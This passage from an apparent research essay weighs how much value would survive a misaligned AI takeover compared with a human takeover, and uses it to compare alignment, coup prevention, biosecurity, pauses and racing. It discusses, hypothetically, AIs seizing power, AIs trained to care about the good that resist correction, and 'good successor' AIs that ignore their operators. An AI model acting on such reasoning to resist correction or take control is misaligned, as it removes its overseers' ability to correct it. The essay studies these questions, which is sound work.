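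The main question is therefore which civilisation would cause more suffering. Gloor expects misaligned AIs to create many minds as tools. They might build robot supervisors and scientists that can suffer, or simulate the history of evolution in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. AIs that did not care about suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest gain in efficiency. They might also fight or threaten one another. Some of this assumes that software can suffer, but Gloor thinks even a 5% chance would matter, given how many such minds there could be.

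Humans in control of aligned AI would probably try to avoid much of this, but they might still simulate wild nature because it is beautiful, or fill video games with characters who can suffer. A society that gave everyone an enormous share of the universe to use as they liked would give some of it to sadists. Near misses are also a danger. For instance, an AI might try to create as many happy minds as possible but be wrong about what makes a mind happy.

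Gloor concluded that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for these views if researchers give little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. Taking care includes building AIs that people can still correct, and not trying to write a full set of human values into early systems, because an error might reverse some of those values.

The case for preventing extinction is much weaker on these views, since survival makes it possible to spread suffering through space. But Gloor says that people who hold them should not increase extinction risks, and should look for ways of reducing suffering that others can support. He also thought that civilisation would probably recover from most pandemics and nuclear wars, perhaps with worse values or more conflict, so work that keeps the world stable could reduce later suffering.

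A critic objected that Gloor's category is too broad to base advice on. It includes people who think no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, who might welcome an empty universe, and people who give suffering only a little extra weight, who might want humanity to settle the stars. Gloor agreed that the second group belongs with the optimists in practice. Where someone falls depends on how much weight they give suffering and on how much suffering they expect the future to contain, and that forecast is very uncertain.

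### If value has an upper limit

Total utilitarians think that two equally good galaxies are worth twice as much as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a total utilitarian would therefore give up an excellent society that never leaves our solar system for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, even if everyone died whenever the gamble failed. Many people find that absurd. One response is that the value of the future has an upper limit, which a moderately large civilisation can approach.

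For example, suppose the value of the future is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of solar systems that contain such a society. One solar system is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and the 10²² stars that humanity might reach are worth almost exactly 1. If shared human control would achieve nearly all of that value, r would be 0.5 for a takeover that left people one excellent solar system and 0.9 for one that left them nine. For a total utilitarian, nine systems would add almost nothing to r. Even a billionth of the reachable stars would be ten trillion stars, but AIs that gave up a billionth of their resources to spare humanity might not let people have them.

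A person with this view could have strong reasons to care whether AIs leave humanity a decent home and little reason to care about the rest of space. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few versions of the view imply this. If the limit on value applies to the whole universe, including any aliens beyond our reach, then our own contribution is tiny. Over such a small range, value rises almost linearly, so in practice the view agrees with total utilitarianism. The view makes the rest of space matter little only if the limit applies just to the difference that civilisation from Earth makes.

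Such a view also has to combine good and bad things. One method sets separate limits on the total value of good things and the total badness of bad things, then subtracts the second from the first. In the example, if good lives filled all 10²² star systems except one, and that one was as bad as each of the others was good, the future would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it would score without the bad system. Human-led and AI-led futures would probably both contain far more suffering than that and both score close to 0. The comparison between them would then depend on tiny differences. If there were no limit on the bad side, it would depend mostly on which future had less suffering.

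The other method subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the limit to what remains. A flawed AI civilisation could therefore score well despite some suffering. But if AIs fill a million galaxies with misery and enough others with happiness to cancel it exactly, the result is worth 0, the same as extinction. If the AIs then add one excellent society around one star, the value jumps to 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it strange that so small a change could matter so much.

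They also note that a limit on the difference we make can rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness and a better chance of reaching some. These are serious problems, though giving up a good society for a 0.001% chance of a vast one seems at least as hard to accept. Someone who keeps the limit despite these problems can reasonably give r a high value, provided they expect a takeover to leave people well off or to produce a decent AI civilisation.

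### The same probabilities, two rankings

A hypothetical foundation can make only one of three grants. An alignment grant would lower the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 0.20 percentage points, and a coup-prevention grant would lower the chance of a human takeover by 0.30 points. A biosecurity grant would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.02 points and the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 1 point. If a grant prevents a takeover or extinction, shared human control follows instead. For simplicity, the smaller pandemic has no long-run effects, and nobody replaces humanity after extinction. All these numbers are invented.

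The foundation's first adviser is a total utilitarian who puts r at 0.2, in the middle of Greenblatt's range, and the value of a human takeover, h, at 0.4. The second cares only about people alive today. She expects an AI takeover to kill half of them and the survivors to get the new medicine, so she uses 0.5 in place of r. She expects a dictator to spare nearly everyone and share the medicine widely, so she uses 0.9 in place of h. The table shows each grant's gain as a percentage of the value of shared human control.

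| Grant | Total utilitarian | Present people only |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Biosecurity | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.12 |
| Preventing coups | 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

The first adviser ranks coups first, then alignment, then biosecurity. The second ranks them in the opposite order, although the two agree on every probability. Most of the value she sees in biosecurity comes from protection against the smaller pandemic, which hardly matters to someone adding up welfare over billions of years.

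Her ranking depends on how many people she expects a takeover to kill, although Greenblatt wrote that, on typical views, expecting 25% or 90% of people to die should not change people's actions much. With Levin's 89%, alignment is worth 0.20 × 0.89 = 0.18 and moves from second place to first. It also comes first if half survive but the AIs keep the medicine from them, since existing people would then lose almost all of their 1,400 years. The first adviser's ranking would not change in either case unless the forecast also changed his estimate of r.

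### Choosing between projects when unsure

Suppose the foundation's director thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right. If shared human control is equally important on both views, she can average the columns. Alignment then ranks first with 0.13, although neither adviser ranked it first, followed by preventing coups with about 0.11 and biosecurity with 0.07.

The assumption of equal importance is hard to defend, because a total utilitarian sees far more at stake in the future than someone who counts only eight billion people. But the director does not need exact weights in this example. Alignment stays first as long as she gives the total utilitarian between one-seventh and 3.5 times as much weight as the other adviser. Above that range, preventing coups comes first, and below it, biosecurity does.

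Other choices are much more sensitive to the weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe option, which gives a 90% chance of an excellent society in our solar system, with a bold one, which gives a 70% chance of a near-best future but also a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. They divide their confidence equally between three utilitarian views with different limits on value. If all three views treat the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large, the safe option is much better and the bold one is far worse than extinction. If the views are scaled by how widely values vary on each, the two options are nearly equal. A third method, which matches the views in pairs wherever they seem to agree, makes the bold option clearly better. The two methods they find most plausible give more weight to views without an upper limit, which would push the director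 towards the total utilitarian.

She could avoid a common scale by having delegates for each view bargain, an arrangement philosophers call a moral parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Suppose the foundation can afford two grants. If each adviser chooses one, the grants go to coup prevention and biosecurity, which together are worth 0.20 to the total utilitarian and 0.15 to the other adviser. Two alignment grants would be worth 0.32 and 0.20, so both advisers would do better by agreeing to fund alignment. This holds as long as the second alignment grant achieves more than half as much as the first.

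Bargaining also helps when views conflict more sharply. A suffering-focused delegate might oppose biosecurity work that prevents extinction but support alignment research aimed at avoiding the worst failures. Gloor recommends looking for projects of this kind, which delegates for several views would support and none would strongly oppose. His examples include AI policy work that prevents a reckless race between developers.

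One of Barnett's readers argued that total utilitarians should support alignment even if they think it is neutral, because people who remain in control can still hand the universe to AIs later if that turns out to be best. Barnett answered that this option is worth having only if people would use it well, and he doubts that they would. Gloor has a similar doubt about the argument for preventing extinction so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. If careful and compassionate people are in charge by then, most of the danger will already have passed, and if they are not, perhaps nobody will ask the question. He thinks the argument has force for someone who already finds the optimistic views fairly likely, but that a credence of 1% to 20% in them is not enough on its own to make preventing extinction a top priority.

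## Improving what follows a takeover, and choosing how fast to build AI

The comparisons so far have treated the residual share, r, as a fact to estimate. But the people who train AI systems also influence what those systems would do with the world if they seized it, so some people could work on raising r, as MacAskill and Trammell recommend. If the chance of a misaligned takeover is P and a project raises r by d, then:

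gain = P × d

With a 30% risk of takeover, raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so raising r is worth as much as cutting the risk by about 3.3 points. If the risk is only 5%, the same increase in r is worth a cut of about 0.6 points. Work on raising r should therefore matter most to people who expect alignment to fail, although many of them also doubt that it can succeed.

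Preventing a takeover and improving what follows one are partial substitutes, because the improvement only matters if a takeover happens. Starting from a 30% risk and r = 0.1, cutting the risk to 20% raises expected value by 0.09, and raising r to 0.5 raises it by 0.12. Doing both raises it by 0.17, less than the sum of 0.21. Improving human values has the opposite effect, since it makes preventing a takeover more valuable.

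### Decent values as a fallback

Developers can try to make an AI want good outcomes, which MacAskill calls value-alignment. They can also make it corrigible, so that it lets people correct it or switch it off, or control it, for example by having other AIs check its actions and report anything suspicious. If corrigibility and control fail, they can't improve what happens afterwards, but good values still might. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing society of their own on Earth, and do something fairly good with the rest of space, even if the result seemed alien. An AI's values would also matter if a pandemic killed everyone but left AIs able to run and expand civilisation.

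MacAskill thinks this argument is limited because developers who fail badly enough for an AI to take over have probably also failed to give it desirable goals. So d has to measure the improvement in the cases where a takeover happens. Suppose a training method makes the future after a takeover worth 0.5 instead of 0.1 whenever it works, and that it works on 40% of all AIs but on only 5% of those that would seize power. It then raises r by 0.02, not by the 0.16 that the 40% success rate would imply. At a 30% risk of takeover, raising r by 0.02 is worth as much as cutting the risk by 0.7 percentage points, whereas raising it by 0.16 would be worth as much as cutting the risk by 5.3 points. The difference would be smaller if, as Davidson suspects, AIs can refuse to cooperate and still have good goals.

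MacAskill points to research suggestions by Lukas Finnveden that might help. Experiments could show which of an AI's personality traits are easiest to influence, and philosophers could work out which traits people would want in an AI that turned out to be misaligned. MacAskill would like AIs to be morally uncertain and to care about doing good, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a good enough way of reasoning about morality is a much broader target than a good enough set of moral beliefs. An AI with a slightly flawed method might correct itself, but one with slightly flawed beliefs would be more likely to protect them. He doubts companies will build such AIs, because companies want models that give predictable answers and avoid controversy, and have little interest in improving futures where people have lost power.

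A newsletter from Forethought defends a deliberate version of this, in which people hand over control to AIs that pursue the good. It suggests a deal in which current human values govern nearby space while distant regions are used to create as much value as possible. The proposal concerns a voluntary handover rather than a misaligned takeover, but an AI that favoured such a split might also keep to it after seizing power. People who care mainly about humanity and people who add up welfare across the universe would then both get much of what they want.

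Making the worst outcomes less likely would also raise r. An AI might, for example, torture simulations of its enemies or create suffering workers of the kind Gloor describes. An AI that wanted only paperclips would be an improvement if it had no desire for revenge and avoided creating minds that suffer. If 1% of takeovers would lead to futures worth −10, halving that chance raises r by 0.05, even if the futures that replace them are worth 0. With a 30% risk of takeover, this raises the expected value of the future by 0.015.

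MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as happiness once we allow for moral uncertainty. He still suspects that work on creating good futures generally deserves priority, because he expects people and AIs to miss chances to do good more often than they create bad things. Reliable ways of preventing extreme suffering are also hard to find, and he reports that many people who focus on it have concluded that they are "clueless". Halving the risk in the example may therefore be much harder than the risk's small size suggests.

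### Which AIs would be good successors

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* analyses a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see in charge. He called this his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy. He counts an AI as a good successor if giving it control of the world is better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the future under an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

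Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He said more thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%. If r would otherwise be zero, recovering 25% would raise it to 0.25.

Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI deserves compassion with whether it would use the universe well. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve decent treatment, without wanting anything that would make the future better. People who welcome any AI descendants tend to picture them as children who will fill space with strange art, but Christiano finds an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit just as realistic. Companies will also be able to make AIs that are very good at evoking sympathy, so people's feelings about an AI may be a poor guide to whether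 it should have power.

Christiano argues that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He imagines people simulating Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. The people then show its inhabitants the real world and give them control. Because the inhabitants run on computers, they can think much faster than we do and survive ecological disasters, so they may have a better chance of building aligned AI. If every civilisation did this rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction, each would give up its own planet and get one from another civilisation.

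Selfish civilisations could exploit the exchange by accepting new planets while keeping their own. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people and releasing only those who would make the same offer to others. A critic replied that the testers would have to predict how aliens behave in a situation that would take too much computing power to simulate, because it would include the aliens' own simulation of a third civilisation. Understanding an alien society that well might be as hard as alignment. Christiano thought this would be manageable, because the testers could rerun history under many conditions and ask the simulated people to explain how their society makes decisions.

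Christiano admits that this would be a hopeless way to build an AI. But he thinks that if one unaligned AI would be acceptable, many others probably would be too, and that it is worth finding out which. Some readers objected that a successor whose values we like is already aligned in the way that matters. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Christiano calls an AI aligned only if it is trying to do what its operators want. If an AI ignored its operators, took over and built a future they would have loved, he would count that as a misaligned takeover, but r would be close to 1.

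Knowing more about good successors could change which AI a company builds. Suppose a company about to launch an AI can choose between two designs. The first has a 25% chance of taking over and would then leave nothing of value. The second has a 30% chance of taking over but would then leave 60% of the future's value. The expected loss is 0.25 for the first and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the second, so a company that only tried to minimise the risk of takeover would wrongly choose the first. Christiano still strongly prefers an aligned AI to a probably good successor, because people who stay in control can hand over power later.

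### Side effects on the risk of takeover

Some work on r could also make takeovers less likely. MacAskill describes "modest" AIs, which gain little from ruling the world, perhaps because they are risk-averse and satisfied with moderate resources. Such an AI has less reason to seize power, and if it did anyway, it might leave most of the universe to others. He also suggests giving AIs attractive alternatives to a takeover, such as payment for their work and rights to good treatment, but warns that granting too many rights too early could make losing control more likely.

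Teaching an AI to care about doing good could make a takeover more likely, since the AI might resist correction when it thinks its operators are wrong. MacAskill considers this a real and possibly major conflict with corrigibility. If the training raises r from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss from each takeover falls from 0.9 to 0.7. A 30% takeover risk could then rise to almost 39% before the training did more harm than good. If the training raised r only to 0.15, that limit would be about 32%.

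Complacency is another danger. Christiano says he is a bit scared of the topic because it seems to give people "a license to hope for the best", and because they will have only one chance to build this kind of AI. If news that r had risen from 0.1 to 0.2 led developers to relax, and the risk of takeover rose from 30% to 34%, the expected loss would rise from 0.27 to 0.272. If the news turned out to be wrong, as it might, and r were still 0.1, the loss would be 0.306. Research on r is therefore safest when developers keep the same standards for launching an AI whatever the research finds.

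### What a delay gains and costs

If a delay lowers the risk of takeover by x and shared human control follows instead, it gains x(1 − r). For a total utilitarian, the lost time itself matters very little. Bostrom argued early on that avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of losing everything is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If r is 0.5, avoiding a point of takeover risk is still worth a delay of five million years, and if r is 0.99, it is worth 100,000. So if lost time were the only downside of delay, a total utilitarian would be willing to wait unless r was extremely close to 1 or above it.

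Other dangers build up during the wait, however. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the one-off risk of launching a very capable AI with the risks that the world runs every year without it. The same reasoning can include r. Let b now stand for the yearly chance of extinction without successors, and let s be the fraction of the remaining takeover risk that safety work removes each year. Waiting pays until the takeover risk has fallen to:

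b ÷ [(b + s)(1 − r)]

The table assumes that b is 0.2%, s is 10%, the takeover risk starts at 20%, and AI removes the other dangers once it arrives.

| r | Takeover risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 23 years |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 16 years |
| 0.9 | 19.6% | 2 months |

A small residual share (r) hardly changes the best delay, and even r = 0.5 shortens it by only about seven years. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that people who care mostly about their own survival should be willing to gamble more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer might use better techniques to launch sooner at the same level of danger.

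A delay can also change who is in charge when AI arrives. If it lowers the risk of an AI takeover by x but raises the risk of a human takeover by y, the gain is x(1 − r) − y(1 − h), where h is the value of a human takeover. Suppose a government stops all private AI projects, which lowers the risk of an AI takeover by two percentage points but gives officials an opportunity to seize power, raising the risk of a human takeover by three. With h = 0.4, the delay gains 0.002 if r is 0 and loses 0.002 if r is 0.2. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight, a greater risk of coups and perhaps less competent alignment work. In that case, both the takeover risk and r might get worse.

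### Barnett's case against a pause

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster progress mainly because it could benefit the billions of people alive today. He argues that Bostrom's reasoning about the vast future does not apply to an AI takeover, because AIs would probably settle space in our place. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and thinks it would be an absolute disaster for everyone alive, but not an astronomical one.

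Barnett therefore compares the people AI might kill with the people it might save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says that during those ten years, disease and ageing would kill nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived.

A rough count supports both judgements. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Among eight billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The one-year delay would prevent 800 million expected deaths, but 62 million people would die during it. The ten-year delay would prevent 80 million, but about 620 million would die during it. If AI would have saved everyone who dies during the delay, each year of waiting has to lower extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage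 points to break even. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity and the survivors would get the new medicine, each year has to lower takeover risk by about 1.6 points. AI wouldn't save everyone immediately, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

Barnett also doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he thinks that language models are improving in the same way. He sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an elaborate deception. One reader answered that this is an argument for gradual progress, because people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. The comparison with aeroplanes is weakest for takeover itself. Investigators can study a crash and ground the fleet, but nobody could correct the mistake after a successful takeover.

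Another reader suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in every hospital, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects AIs that can replace human workers in many jobs to do far more for health than specialised tools, and says the features that make them useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, a pause on dangerous systems would also give up most of the medical benefits.

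Even at r = 0.5, replacement could lose an astronomical amount of value. To set the distant future aside, Barnett needs either a mean r very close to 1 or a reason to think that nobody can predict the difference. He relies mostly on the second. He says that supporters of delay have to show that it would permanently improve the future, not just postpone a transition to AI control that will happen anyway. The calculation can include this as a discount. If two-thirds of the takeovers that a delay prevents would happen later, the gain is x(1 − r) ÷ 3, which might still be enormous for a total utilitarian. The gain disappears only if almost all of the prevented takeovers would happen later, or if the later ones would be much worse.

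Some critics accept Barnett's focus on the present but dispute his estimates. One agreed that a pause would be a mistake if future people had no moral weight and each year of waiting lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point, but expected a considerably larger reduction. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett had found a long delay clearly beneficial on only one of the three moral views he considered, the one that values the human species in itself.

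### Bostrom on when to launch

The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which existing people gain from a launch at any risk of death below 97%, offers a choice only between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety improve with time. If p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces this danger, the delay that gives existing people the longest lives is:

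(1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate today, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year (s = 0.105), the best delay is zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20% and a little over nine years for 50%. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished.

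Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence may be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, since it is far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone. The formula can account for this if p is the chance of takeover multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the share of their future that existing people would keep. With a 50% chance of takeover and r = 0, the best delay is 9.4 years. If half of the people survive and get the new medicine, r is 0.5 and the best delay falls to 2.8 years. If half survive but only live out their natural lives, r is about 0.014 and the best delay is still 9.2 years. So for existing people, how AIs would treat survivors could matter more than whether anyone survives.

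Safety will probably improve unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. That favours a pause of a few months or a small number of years at that point, before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would also be a good time to improve r, since researchers could examine the values of the AI that might take over. If it cut a 30% takeover risk by two percentage points and raised r from 0.1 to 0.15, expected value would rise by 0.032, compared with 0.018 from the lower risk alone.

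Who pauses also matters. Bostrom thinks it is safest for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last too long, and a worldwide ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. If less scrupulous developers carried on in secret, r could fall. For example, a pause that lowered the takeover risk from 30% to 29% but also lowered r from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the expected loss from 0.24 to about 0.247.

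Bostrom says in the introduction to his forum post that he left the effects on future generations for later work. One reader worried that people would quote the calculations as a general argument for speed, despite the paper's statement that it supports no particular policy. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. A harsher response, *Full speed ahead*, describes his paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But in the paper's models, waiting is better when the danger is high and safety work is making steady progress, even though the models ignore everyone not yet born.

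### Racing a rival

A government may refuse to slow down because it thinks a rival's victory would be bad for the world. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 20%, and if AI does not take over, the government and its rival are equally likely to win. The government's victory leads to shared human control, worth 1, and the rival's leads to a human takeover, worth h. Racing raises the government's chance of winning, if AI does not take over, from 50% to 70%, but it raises the risk of AI takeover to 25%.

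| Value of the rival's victory (h) | r | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.008 |

A higher r makes racing more attractive, because the takeovers that racing causes do less damage. If the rival's victory is worth 0.9, racing becomes worthwhile once r exceeds 0.65, but if it is worth 0.6, racing is worthwhile even at r = 0. The case for racing is therefore strongest for someone who expects a poor future under the rival and a fairly good one under misaligned AI. Someone who thinks that all human-led futures are nearly equal in value, and that a misaligned takeover would leave nothing of value, should want both sides to slow down.

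The rival can speed up too. If that returns the odds of winning to 50%, the race's only effect is the extra five percentage points of takeover risk. With h = 0.6, both sides racing then lowers expected value by 0.04 at r = 0 and by 0.015 at r = 0.5. A higher r shrinks this loss, but racing produces a gain only if r exceeds the average value of the two possible human victories, which is 0.8 here.

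An agreement could make the rival's victory less threatening. MacAskill suggests that the United States might promise to share power and the benefits of superintelligence, and to respect China's sovereignty, in return for being allowed to develop superintelligence alone. He thinks this would serve America's interest, since 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. If similar promises raised the value of either side's victory for the other from 0.6 to 0.9, racing would go from a gain of 0.020 to a loss of 0.033 when r = 0.

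MacAskill calls such a deal "a hard ask" because the promises must be credible and each side must be able to check the other's computing power or researchers. He is more hopeful about limits on things that are hard to hide, such as the number of new power stations each year. One country could announce and keep to a limit, the other could do the same, and each could respond if the other cheated. The countries could start before they trusted each other enough for a larger deal, and at first each would risk only a year's growth.

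## Who relies on which assumption

Few people have published a number for r. Greenblatt puts it at 0.1 to 0.3, Barnett's argument for total utilitarians implies about 1, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost nothing of value after a takeover. In MacAskill's main model, the classic takeover is a near-total loss, while Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover is less bad than human takeover. Most surveys, rankings, funders and companies state no assumption, and their choices are usually consistent with many values of r.

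### A survey that merged two outcomes

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The attendees were leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a mean of 34.1% and a median of 25%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

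The question asks for only one probability, so the answer doesn't reveal how bad the respondent thinks disempowerment would be. Two people could give the same probability and still disagree widely about that.

| | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 5% | 1% |
| Misaligned takeover | 20% | 24% |
| Answer to the survey | 25% | 25% |
| r | 0 | 0.5 |
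| Expected loss | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The first respondent expects to lose almost twice as much as the second, and gains twice as much from each percentage point of takeover risk that alignment work removes. Someone who answered 13% and thought both outcomes worthless would sound far more optimistic than the second respondent but expect the same loss. If the second respondent thought r was −0.5, their expected loss would be 0.37, which is larger than the probability they gave.

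The real respondents also disagreed about what to count. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another left out futures in which people deliberately hand power to AI successors that keep many human values. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. This is close to saying that r could be well above zero, though the respondent gave no number for it. Some respondents may also have included human takeovers, since a permanent dictatorship would disempower nearly everyone.

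In the online discussion of the results, one person gave separate estimates for the chance of AI takeover within ten years (about 35%) and the death toll (close to Greenblatt's estimate). An answer to a third question, about the value of the future after a takeover, would have been enough to calculate an expected loss.

The organisers also asked whether each problem should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored highest, with a mean of 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Work on better futures scored 0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

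Other explanations fit that last score better than the idea that attendees expect a misaligned takeover to leave a good deal of value. The question was about changes to current spending, and alignment already gets far more than the other two. One respondent thought all the problems deserved much more support and had answered mainly according to how neglected each one was. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. A high r would not explain this pattern. If early AIs are unusually likely to have learned human values, as MacAskill and Taylor suggest, people who expect AI soon should expect a higher r and want less work on takeover, not more.

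In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI, such as concentrated power and the lock-in of authoritarian rule, could be as important as alignment and deserved much more attention. The strength of this claim depends on r. Suppose the chance of a misaligned takeover is 20%. If r = 0, the risks from aligned AI would need to include, for example, a 40% chance of halving the future's value to be as important. If r = 0.5, a 20% chance would be enough. The attendees may also have meant that extra work on these risks would achieve as much as extra work on alignment, which could be true even at r = 0 because so few people work on them.

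Critics doubted that the sample represented the field. One said that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views and had recommended memos on human takeover. An organiser replied that some attendees answered after reading the memos, but that many had probably thought about these questions before. Another critic listed five schools of thought that such a meeting might miss, including Yudkowsky's school and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee judged that about half of them were decently represented. Those two groups include some of the firmest believers in near-total loss, so a broader sample might have given misaligned takeover a higher score.

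### The 80,000 Hours ranking

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has ranked risks from AI first since 2016. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Forethought reports that extreme power concentration is now second, and that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 list, with power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third.

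The published reasons for the change include no estimate of r or h. 80,000 Hours wrote that it was unsure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs would be, but that because so few people work on them, they might deserve even more consideration from job-seekers than AI takeover. It also said that the problem might look less pressing after more study, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list. Both r and h would affect the estimate of severity, but the announcement does not compare what would be left after each kind of takeover.

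Neglect could support the ranking without such a comparison. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens of people on many other risks. Suppose 50 people work on preventing human takeovers. The earlier comparison of coup prevention with alignment, with its 5% and 20% risks and equal tractability, can use people instead of dollars. One more person working on human takeover is then worth this much relative to one more working on alignment:

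(5% ÷ 20%) × (1,000 ÷ 50) × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − r) = 5(1 − h) ÷ (1 − r)

If a misaligned AI takeover would leave none of the future's value (r = 0), the extra person does more good working to prevent human takeover than AI takeover when h, the share of value left after a human takeover, is below 0.8. If AI takeover would leave half the value (r = 0.5), the threshold rises to 0.9. So a person who thinks AI takeover destroys everything could still send the next recruit to work on preventing coups, provided they expect a dictator to waste more than a fifth of the future's value.

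However, the ranking does not determine where most people should work. In its profile of power concentration, 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and thinks that for now most people should keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It says the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help. That advice depends on skill and on how well anyone understands the problem, neither of which has much to do with r.

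r depends partly on questions that appear elsewhere on the list. In 2025, 80,000 Hours gave more prominence to "emerging challenges", including the moral status of digital minds and "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. 80,000 Hours lists these as separate problems and does not use them to adjust the importance of AI takeover in the announcement.

### What funding shares reveal

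Open Philanthropy was the largest grantmaker in the effective altruism community in 2024. According to a count from its grant database, 18.4% of its grant money that year went to potential risks from advanced AI and 4.0% to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Another 15.7% went to building capacity for work on global catastrophic risks, perhaps half of it for AI safety alone. These categories don't show spending on power concentration separately.

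The first two shares amount to 4.6 dollars for AI for every dollar for biosecurity. Under the earlier rule for splitting a budget, this ratio equals k(1 − r), where k is alignment's lead at r = 0. The split therefore fits a funder who thinks k is 4.6 and r is 0, but it fits equally well if k is 9.2 and r is 0.5. This calculation ignores the extra value that a positive r gives to preventing extinction. Some biosecurity grants may also be meant mainly to protect people alive today.

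Grants for extinction risks other than AI averaged about half as much as those for AI safety from 2022 to 2024, but the split was much less even in 2024 alone. A funder's opinion of AI civilisations is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time. New opportunities, a higher estimate of AI risk or a few large grants could each explain the shift even if r stayed the same.

Spending may also be a poor measure of funders' priorities. Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talented people rather than funds. If so, a funder that wanted to support more work on coups or better futures might struggle to find people to fund, and its grants would reflect who was available as much as what it valued.

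Funders rarely address r in their published reasoning. Zach Freitas-Groff, who works on AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, praises Forethought for asking how to get "genuinely good outcomes—not just human survival". This is a reason to care about the quality of the future as well as its existence, but not an estimate of how good a future run by misaligned AIs would be. There are also fewer organizations left to study the question. Forethought notes that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy's former worldview investigations team no longer exist.

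### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

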